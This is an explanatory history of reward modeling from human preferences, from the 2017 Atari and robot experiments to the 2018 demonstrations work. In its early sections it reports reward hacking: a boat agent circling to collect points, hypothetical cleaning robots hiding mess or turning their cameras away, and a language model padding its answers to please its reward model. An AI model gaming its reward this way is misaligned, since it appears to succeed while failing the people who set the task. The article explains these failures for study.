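# DeepMind's reward-modeling experiments, from Atari games to interactive agents (2017–2022)

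## Why researchers tried to learn rewards from people

Reward modeling is a reinforcement learning method in which people judge samples of an agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict those judgements, and the agent practises until the network scores its behaviour highly. It is meant to make reinforcement learning easier to use outside games, where most tasks have no built-in score. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, tried it on Atari video games, on simulated and real robots, and on agents that follow instructions inside a simulated house. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, took part in the early work.

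### How reinforcement learning works

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes the usual setup, in which an agent acts in an environment one small step at a time. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The part of the agent that chooses actions based on observations is called its policy. In the experiments from 2017 to 2022, the policy was a neural network, and training adjusted its weights.

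The adjustment is based on a reward function, a rule that scores each step with a number. In an Atari game, that number can be the points gained on the step. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a single game, and the agent trains to make the total reward of its episodes as large as possible. The total is often discounted to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

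The agent learns by trying actions, without being told which are correct. The training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high total rewards more likely. A move can affect the score long after it is made, so the algorithm has to work out which past actions deserve the credit (the credit assignment problem). This takes a lot of practice. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) puts the requirement for Atari games at tens of millions of video frames.

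Games suit reinforcement learning because they come with a score. Tasks such as ordering food, answering emails and running a business have no built-in score, as Leike and colleagues point out, so somebody has to supply the reward function.

### Why a clean table is hard to score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a robot cleaning a table as one of its examples of why reward functions are hard to write. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. If the programmer gives a point for every step on which the camera shows no dirty plates, the robot can earn points by clearing the table, but also by throwing a cloth over the plates, sweeping them onto the floor, or turning its camera to the wall. Turning the camera is probably the easiest of these to discover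 by chance. If the programmer instead gives a point for each plate removed, the best policy is to keep putting a plate back and removing it again. The programmer can add penalties for returning plates, breaking them or spilling water, but each penalty prevents only a failure that someone foresaw.

These failures are variations on those of a fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The robot shuts its eyes when it is rewarded for seeing no mess, and makes new messes when it is rewarded for cleaning up. In another version, its designers notice that a good cleaner uses a lot of bleach, so they reward the robot for using bleach, and it pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connect that case with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

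Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward from the reward function but fails to do what people wanted. The best-known real case involves a boat in the video game Coast Runners and is the subject of OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). DeepMind (2020) later explained that the agent was supposed to finish a race quickly, and that its designers had added a small reward for hitting green blocks along the track to help it learn. The agent could then earn the most reward by driving in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

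A formal definition of reward hacking came only in 2022, after most of the experiments, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues). The paper compares two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent trains on. J₁(π) is the expected total reward that policy π earns under the true function, and J₂(π) is its expected total under the proxy. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In that case, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

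In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. Because the omitted room is worth only 1, this proxy may prefer one of two equally good policies, but it never prefers the worse one.

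Cases like the second depend on limiting the set of policies. Once the set includes all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that no pair of reward functions is unhackable unless one function ranks all policies equal or both rank them identically. They suggest that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. Their definition is strict, though, because a single bad pair of policies makes two reward functions hackable, however unlikely training is to move from the better policy to the worse. It therefore cannot predict how often a given agent will go wrong, which has to be tested by experiment. Practitioners still meet the problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a practical daily issue", with examples ranging from a robot that triggers a sensor without doing its task to a language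 model that pads its answers because its reward model favours length.

### Demonstrations and direct feedback

People who cannot write down what they want may be able to demonstrate it. In behavioural cloning (BC), a person does the task, the computer records what the person saw and did at each step, and a policy is trained to copy the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to estimate a reward function that would explain them, then trains an agent on that function with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys both methods and their drawbacks. Good demonstrations are expensive and contain mistakes, and some tasks are too hard for people to do well.

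People cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's, an example Christiano and colleagues mention. An agent that copies a person will also usually do no better than that person.

Many tasks are easier to judge than to do, and a second tradition asked people only to judge. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent fits a model of these signals and at each step picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It looks no further ahead, and Knox and Stone argue that it does not need to, because an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term consequences and so solved the credit assignment problem.

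Training an agent directly on a person's feedback works well when the person can do the task and the agent can learn it quickly. Warnell and colleagues gave TAMER a deep neural network and applied it to the Atari game Bowling, where standard methods had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 after training that could last days. With fifteen minutes of feedback, their agent outscored human players, and often its own trainers. But Bowling is a favourable case, because a few thousand steps are enough to learn it. Warnell and colleagues estimated that the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues needed about 10 million steps. A person scoring one step per second would need nearly 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to train a single agent on a single task. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before it could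 be used to train deep reinforcement learning systems.

### The reward model

Their remedy was to let people judge a small sample and have a network generalise to the rest. This network, the reward model, stands in for the hand-written reward function. The scheme consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
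2. The system picks pairs of clips, short segments of the agent's recorded behaviour, and a person states which of the two is better.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, so that its scores agree with the person's choices as nearly as possible.

As the policy trains on the reward model's predictions, people judge samples of its new behaviour and researchers refit the reward model to those judgments. A TAMER agent also fits a model to human feedback, but it takes whichever next action has the highest predicted reward. The new agent instead maximises the sum of predicted rewards over many steps. People can therefore judge results without knowing which actions led to them, because reinforcement learning works out which actions deserve credit. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed the scheme as a general way to build agents that act as their users intend. They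 also pointed out that, because the goal and the behaviour sit in separate networks, researchers can switch to a better learning algorithm and keep the reward model.

Fitting a reward to human comparisons was by then several years old. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare two short runs from the same starting point, though the "expert" in their experiments was a program that knew the target policy. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked for rankings of whole demonstrations by the agent, and needed only a couple of dozen on two small simulated problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, explicitly allowed for users who contradict themselves. All of these assumed simple settings, with features or distance measures chosen in advance. Christiano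 and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling up to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games with no hand-made features.

A more immediate forerunner is the 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues. It suggests training a model to predict reward from a few labelled episodes, then using the model's estimates for the rest, with Atari as a test case.

The same paper contains the main objection to the remedy. A learned reward function over complex inputs may assign absurdly high values to some of them, and an agent that searches for reward is well placed to find them. Amodei and colleagues note that training the reward model in advance and then freezing it would stop the agent from influencing it, but would also prevent anyone from correcting it later. By 2022 there was evidence for the objection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*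 (2022) states that reward functions learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious mistakes but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments. A reward model therefore relies less on the programmer's foresight and more on how well the network generalises. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often people can check the network's scores against the agent's behaviour.

### The experiments in order

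- **2017.** Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons of clips, in Atari games and simulated robotics. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind.
- **2018.** Borja Ibarz and colleagues, again from both laboratories, combined comparisons with demonstrations in Atari. At about the same time Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues learned rewards for language instructions from examples of the goal reached. Leike, Martic and Legg were among the authors of that year's alignment proposal.
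- **2019.** Serkan Cabi and colleagues at DeepMind took learned rewards to real robots.
- **2020–2022.** DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team placed agents in a simulated house together with people who gave them instructions. The team trained the agents first by imitation and then, in 2022, by reinforcement learning on a reward model as well.

The Atari and interactive-agents papers have largely different authors, so it makes more sense to read the later work as a second attempt at learning rewards from people, in a much messier environment, than as the next stage of one plan.

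## The 2017 experiment: learning a task from comparisons of short clips

To test whether an agent can learn a task from comparisons alone, Christiano and colleagues used fifteen tasks with known scores, eight with simulated robots and seven in Atari games. They withheld the scores from the agents during training, then used the scores to compare these agents with others trained on them in the usual way. They also tried three behaviours that had no score, which they could judge only by watching the result.

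The preference labels came either from people or from a synthetic oracle, a program that picked the clip with the higher true score. The people were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They read a short description of the task and then compared clips, though an author stood in for them on two of the robots. Because the oracle was instant and free, Christiano and colleagues could repeat runs with it, and they used it for all their tests of the method's separate parts.

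### Turning a choice into a reward

The rater watched two clips side by side, each lasting one to two seconds, and pressed an arrow key to choose left, right, tie or "can't tell". The system discarded the "can't tell" answers and stored the rest. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before rating it. They were instructed to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they could prefer a clip even if its agent had fewer lives left.

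The reward model gives each step of a clip a number. Write S₁ and S₂ for the totals of the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal totals give a chance of one half, and the chance climbs towards certainty as S₁ pulls ahead. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

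Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total reward of 2.0 and the other 1.0. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

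The reward model then learns from the person's answer. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that answer. If the person chose the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345. If the person chose the second, it is −ln 0.292 = 1.23. For a tie, it is the average of the two. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the losses over the stored answers, which tends to raise the rewards of steps in clips that people chose and lower the rewards of steps in clips they rejected. People don't mark which moment made a clip better, so the network has to infer this from many clips in which the moment does or does not occur.

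The coin-flip assumption matters most when the totals are far apart. With totals of 12 and 2, the plain formula gives the clip with the higher total a probability of almost 1, so choosing the other clip by mistake just once produces a loss of 10, about as much as thirty answers like the one in the example. With coin flips included, every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss cannot go above 3.

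Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Because the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step would raise both totals by the same amount and leave the network's predictions unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that comparisons can only narrow the true reward down to a family of functions that would all lead to the same choices.

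### Choosing the questions

A single network's prediction doesn't show whether the network was trained on similar clips. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the reward. For each network, they held out about 37% of the labels to check for overfitting.

The system also used the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For every pair it would show, it drew ten candidates, had each network predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks put the chance that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair scores high. If all three rate the clips as about equally good and put the chance at 0.5, the pair scores zero because the predictions don't vary, even though each network is as uncertain as possible about the winner. Christiano and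 colleagues called this method a crude approximation and wrote that the system would ideally pick the comparison whose answer was expected to be most useful.

Before the policy began to learn, raters compared clips of it moving at random, so that it would not start by learning from an untrained reward model. After that, the rate of labeling fell over time. For the robots, the rate was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far, so it halved by two million steps and fell to a quarter of its initial value by six million. This schedule balanced training a good reward model early on against collecting new labels later, when the agent reached situations that nobody had judged. Contractors worked at irregular hours, so the runs with human raters followed the schedule only roughly.

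| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Labels on the untrained policy | a quarter of the total | 500 |
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units | convolutional network that reads four successive frames |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | trust region policy optimization (TRPO) | advantage actor-critic (A2C) |
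| Runs behind each result with synthetic labels | 5 | 3 |
| Runs behind each result with human labels | 1 | 1 |

The policy's objective changes during training because the reward model keeps being updated. Both algorithms in the table are policy-gradient methods, which researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards.

### Information that leaks through the environment

An agent can still learn part of the goal from the environment when the score is hidden. In the standard walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent that collects some positive reward on each step would therefore learn to stay upright to keep the episode going, even if no rater had ever preferred standing. The researchers would then have credited the human labels with behavior that came from the rule for ending episodes.

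Christiano and colleagues removed these signals. The robot episodes no longer stopped at a fall, and the true reward instead included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that they had, and in every game except Pong the oracle counted the end of an episode as a penalty. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen, since a network could have learned to read it, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

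For the robot tasks, the researchers removed the standard rewards' penalty for large forces at the joints, because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. A viewer could therefore in principle judge the true reward by eye, and the results do not cover goals that depend on something the clip does not show.

### Results on the simulated robots

The eight tasks asked simulated bodies to run, hop, swim, reach for a point or balance a pole. With 700 labels, from people or from the oracle, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward on all eight, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the oracle, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A person's choice applies to a whole clip, so the reward model also assigns reward to movements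 that usually come just before success, whereas the hand-written reward may cover only the success itself.

Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. The instructions had told raters to care first about whether the robot was standing upright. The hand-written reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful. The instructions had in effect given raters a good hint, so the Ant result is stronger evidence that people can pass on such a hint through comparisons than that they would have beaten the oracle without one.

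All the results with human feedback, on both robots and games, come from single runs, and a single run of deep reinforcement learning can be misleading. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, described his attempt to rebuild the 2017 system. When he ran three more copies of a job that had worked, on a toy task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, only one succeeded, though the settings were the same. With that much variation between runs, a small gap between one human run and an average of five synthetic ones means little. The nearly uniform success across eight robots is harder to attribute to chance.

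Rahtz also lost a couple of months to a mistake in how his program normalised rewards and pixel data, even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences had looked fine throughout. When he later corrected an error in the network itself, training collapsed, but the accuracy again looked the same. A reward model can therefore agree with the labels and still be useless for training an agent, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for running the agent and watching how it behaves.

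### Results on the Atari games

The games were harder. Learning from pixels took 5,500 human labels per game, and the results varied a good deal.

- **BeamRider and Pong.** Agents with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents with the true score.
- **Seaquest and Q\*bert.** With synthetic labels, agents ended near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, but took longer to get there.
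- **Space Invaders and Breakout.** Agents improved a lot but never caught up. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and reached a score of 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.
- **Enduro.** Human labels beat both the oracle and the standard algorithm that trained on the true score.

In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because raters made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run differently, and labelling in bursts concentrated the answers on a narrow part of the game.

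Enduro is a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the standard algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. An agent trained on the synthetic oracle's comparisons has the same problem, because the oracle counts two clips that both score zero as a tie. A person can see that the car in one clip is catching up with the traffic and the car in the other is not, and contractors tended to reward any progress of this kind. The human-trained agent did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm that handles the game better. Human raters can therefore do better than the oracle when the score gives the agent too little to learn from, even though the oracle's comparisons reflect the score as accurately as possible.

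In Q\*bert, by contrast, the agent that learned from human labels never got past the first level. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours, and Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of the game may be confusing to judge. This fits the fact that the oracle, whose labels came from the score and didn't depend on understanding the picture, eventually trained a good agent on the same game. But there was only one run with human labels, so an unlucky start could also explain the failure.

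Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*. They wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout, and called the Enduro result superhuman.

### Behaviours that have no score

Three tests dropped the true reward altogether, and the authors did the rating themselves.

- **Backflip.** Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.
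- **One-legged running.** Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
- **Driving alongside.** In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It kept this up for a substantial part of the episode, but changes in the background confused it.

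OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a rough comparison between teaching the backflip through human choices and writing a reward by hand. The researchers spent two hours writing a function that rewarded the robot for rotating backwards, with bonuses for height, effort at the joints and moving backwards. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than the one that learned from human choices, which took a person half as long to train. That person had to recognise a good backflip, but did not need to know which of the robot's measurements make a flip look good.

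These tests are the closest to real use but also the hardest to evaluate, because the only measure is whether people like the video. OpenAI notes that the agent can only be as good as the rater's sense of what looks correct, and describes a simulated gripper that appeared to be holding an object but wasn't.

### What each part of the method contributed

Christiano and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained, using 700 synthetic labels for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the games.

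The clearest result was that performance on the robot tasks was much worse when the oracle compared single moments instead of 1.5-second clips. Matching the results from clips would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand any clip, however short, and beyond a certain length their time rose in proportion to the length. The researchers chose the shortest clip past that point, so that raters did not spend most of their effort working out what was happening.

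Choosing questions by disagreement was less convincing. On some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The researchers also tested training the reward model on scores instead of comparisons. The oracle reported each clip's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots, comparisons worked much better. The size of the true reward varies widely there, which makes the numbers hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither version was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The test could not check this, because an oracle is perfectly consistent at both.

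Another version collected all its labels at the start of training and did badly. In Pong, for example, its agent learned to rally without trying to score.

### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. Renting a machine with a graphics processor for a day cost about $25. The 5,000 or so labels took roughly five hours of human work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that efforts to reduce the number of labels were already reaching diminishing returns, because labeling cost about as much as computing.

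Their estimate covers one successful run, but Rahtz's project cost about $850 in computing, mostly for runs that failed or that he needed to repeat. The conclusion also depends on simulated experience being cheap. Leike and colleagues wrote that the same experiment still required people to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method could be useful for real-world problems.

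Christiano and colleagues put the share of behaviour that people reviewed at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website and at less than 1% in the longer version of the paper. The Atari settings imply about 0.55%, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps and a run has 50 million.

### Label efficiency since 2017

Later researchers found that the 2017 method wasted many of its labels. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) rebuilt it with a newer policy-gradient algorithm and tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks. With 2,100 synthetic labels, it did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels, their own method did match its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. These results do not contradict the 2017 method's near-matches with 700 labels, which were on different tasks, but they show that those successes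 did not carry over to bodies that are harder to control.

The first of PEBBLE's two changes concerns the earliest comparisons. An untrained agent moves at random, so comparing two of its clips gives the reward model very little information, yet the 2017 robot runs used a quarter of their labels on such clips. PEBBLE agents first explore without feedback, rewarded for reaching states unlike those they have already visited, so the rater's first clips show a variety of movements. When Lee and colleagues added this step to the 2017 method, its performance improved on two of the three tasks.

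The other change lets the agent reuse its old experience. Algorithms that learn from stored experience need far fewer steps, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them with each update. With both changes, a human trainer taught Hopper to backflip from 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017. In both papers, the researchers did the rating themselves and judged the result by eye, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough figure.

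Later tests only partly supported the 2017 scheme for asking questions. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing pairs by uncertainty, including by the 2017 disagreement rule, beat random choice on Quadruped, a four-legged walker. The *PEBBLE* tests had shown the same on Quadruped but no gain on simpler bodies, which may be why the 2017 results were mixed. Lowering the label rate over time, as the 2017 scheme did, brought no large gain over a constant rate in most *B-Pref* tasks.

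Researchers have continued to improve how comparisons are chosen. *SENIOR* (2025) favours pairs of clips whose movements differ visibly, so that people can compare them easily, and its tests include four tasks on real robots. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use statistical methods from experimental design to choose comparisons in batches, and report results competitive with reinforcement learning on the true reward from a small number of questions. Nabail and colleagues (2026) still describe the early stage of training as a weak point of existing methods. Their agent plans its movements partly to reach situations where its reward model is uncertain. With synthetic labels, it learned faster on average than earlier methods on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

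Developers faced the same questions at a larger scale when they began to train language models on human comparisons, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, call the usual combination of random pairs and the Bradley-Terry model inefficient when labels are scarce. They got better results by pairing items as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward model and the language model after each batch of choices, and use the reward model's uncertainty to select comparisons. The 2017 system already used both ideas. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the 2026 method matched a standard one that used 200,000 labels collected in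 advance. Asghari and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, a thousandfold gain at a million labels.

Most of the reductions since 2017 in the feedback needed to train simulated robots come from experiments with a synthetic oracle, and these reductions are smaller when raters make mistakes. The *B-Pref* tests used simulated raters with human weaknesses, such as one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both the 2017 method and PEBBLE did fairly well when the labels were correct and often poorly when some were wrong. The 2017 method assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which produces only about 5% wrong answers on an obvious pair because a random answer is right half the time.

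Direct comparisons of human labels with labels from a program, or oracle, show a smaller loss in performance. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned from fixed recordings of simulated robots, labeled by either a program or people. The average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with the program and 75.5 with people. The two scores were close on most of the datasets, but on one of the walking tasks the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. For *OPRIDE* (2026), fifteen people with gaming experience compared recorded play from five Atari games, and the method did better on all five than the methods it was compared with. It also relies less on its value estimates where they are uncertain, because noisy human labels make an agent more likely to exploit errors in the learned reward.

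## The 2018 Atari experiment: adding demonstrations

Clips of an untrained agent are a poor basis for comparison, and in some games they are almost useless. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, ladders and traps, such an agent may never score a point, so nearly every pair of clips shows two similar failures. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They also tried to address how little information comparisons provide, which they estimated at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's work.

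An hour of recorded play can contain far more information than an hour of comparisons. A rater who can answer left, right or tie conveys at most about 1.6 bits per comparison, or about 1,200 bits an hour at the rate of 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. A recording of a person playing contains one of 18 joystick actions fifteen times a second, which is at most about 225,000 bits an hour. The actual amounts are lower because some answers and most actions are predictable.

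Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave the agent recordings of an expert game tester before they asked anyone for comparisons. The recordings led the agent to parts of a game that random play would not reach, and the comparisons then let it do more than copy the tester.

### The learning algorithm

The 2017 agents learned with a policy-gradient method. Ibarz and colleagues instead used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had developed at DeepMind (*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, 2017). Its network takes the last four screens as input and gives each of the 18 actions a value, which estimates the discounted total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except on a small share of steps (10% at first, soon falling to 1%) when it tries a random one.

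Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of four losses:

- **The one-step loss** makes successive values agree. Suppose the network values an action at 5.0, the action earns a reward of 0.1, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 5.5. With a discount of 0.99, the first value should have been 0.1 + 0.99 × 5.5 = 5.545, so the loss is the square of the difference, about 0.30.
- **The several-step loss** does the same over a longer stretch, three steps in the 2018 experiment. A reward then affects the values of the actions that led to it sooner.
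- **The margin loss** applies only to the demonstrations, and makes the agent copy them. It requires the value of the expert's action to exceed the value of every other action by at least 1. If the expert moved left, and the network values left at 2.0 and right at 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.5.
- **The weight penalty** keeps the network's weights small, so that it does not simply memorise a few recordings.

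Hester and colleagues explain why training needs both copying and value learning. The expert tried only a few of the possible actions on any screen, so the recordings contain no evidence about the rest, and the network may by chance give some of them very high values. Without the margin loss, the one-step loss would spread these values to earlier screens. With the margin loss alone, the network would rank the expert's actions highest, but its values would not be consistent from one step to the next, so reinforcement learning could not start from them.

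The agent stores its experience in a memory of a million steps and trains on batches drawn from it. New steps eventually replace old ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently and get a bonus that makes the algorithm draw them more often. The agent therefore keeps copying the expert throughout training, which mattered in games where the expert was weak.

Hester and colleagues trained their agents on the true score in 42 games. Over the first million steps, their algorithm, DQfD, beat the same kind of algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of them, and it eventually beat the best demonstration in 14. Agents that only imitated the demonstrations did worse than the demonstrator in every game.

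Ibarz and colleagues replaced the true score with the reward model. Whenever the algorithm drew steps from memory, it recomputed their rewards with the current reward model, so old steps never carried outdated rewards. The results showed that an algorithm that learns values can cope with a changing reward model, as the policy-gradient methods of Christiano and colleagues had.

### The training protocol

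A full run had six stages:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model has not yet learned anything and gives small random rewards, so the agent learns mainly by copying.
2. The agent plays, and the system draws 500 random pairs of clips from its play. An annotator, either a contractor or the synthetic oracle, compares them.
3. In some runs, a program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from stage 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations, and records the demonstration as the better one.
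4. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, with rewards from the trained reward model.
6. The main loop runs 500 times. In each iteration, the agent plays 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then compares new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains for 6,250 batches on the labels collected so far.

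The agent trains on the demonstrations twice. The first round teaches it to play well enough for its clips to be worth comparing. The second is needed because the one-step and several-step losses require a reward for every recorded step, and the reward model can't supply sensible ones until then.

The 500 iterations total 50 million steps. The schedule sets about 50 comparisons per iteration at the start and about five at the end. The oracle labelled clips after every iteration, but contractors did so about every six hours, or once every twelve iterations, so an agent could play for more than a million steps before anyone judged its latest behaviour.

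The reward model used the same network design as in 2017 and the same formula for learning from comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the earlier method of choosing pairs on which several networks disagreed, because they found that it was no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates. They trained a single network on random pairs instead, but kept the 2017 precautions against information leaking through the environment.

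### Games, conditions and human time

The experiment covered nine Atari games. Six came from the 2017 set, which lost only Space Invaders because there were no recordings of it. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them without demonstrations. They compared four conditions:

- **Imitation:** the agent only copies the demonstrations.
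- **No demonstrations:** the agent learns from comparisons alone, as in 2017, but with the new learning algorithm.
- **Demonstrations and preferences:** the agent follows the protocol without stage 3.
- **Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels:** the agent follows the whole protocol.

The three conditions that used comparisons were each run with four label schedules. The hours in the table are calculated at 750 labels an hour, and the last column gives the share of the agent's 50 million steps that the annotator judged.

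| Labels in total | Labels before the main loop | Hours of labelling | Share of steps judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 9.1 | 0.68% |
| 3,400 | 250 | 4.5 | 0.34% |
| 1,700 | 125 | 2.3 | 0.17% |
| 1,133 | 83 | 1.5 | 0.11% |

Ibarz and colleagues state that the agent gets feedback on less than 1% of its experience. This matches the full schedule, in which 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips contain 340,000 steps. The percentage excludes the demonstrations, in which a person chose the action at every step. The demonstrations were short, ranging from about 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

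Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, agents scored higher on the worst of the nine games than they did on the median game with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random play counted as 0 and the best result in their own experiments as 1. A high score therefore does not always mean good play, because in some games none of their agents played well. For demonstrations, the human time includes only the hours the tester spent recording, not the hours spent becoming an expert.

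Most runs used the synthetic oracle, with three runs for each result. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning supplied the labels only in the condition that combined demonstrations and preferences, and only on the two longest schedules.

### Scores by game

The learned-reward scores below come from the full schedule with automatic labels and the synthetic oracle. The scores for imitation and for the true reward come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations.

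| Game | Demonstrator's average | Imitation alone | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
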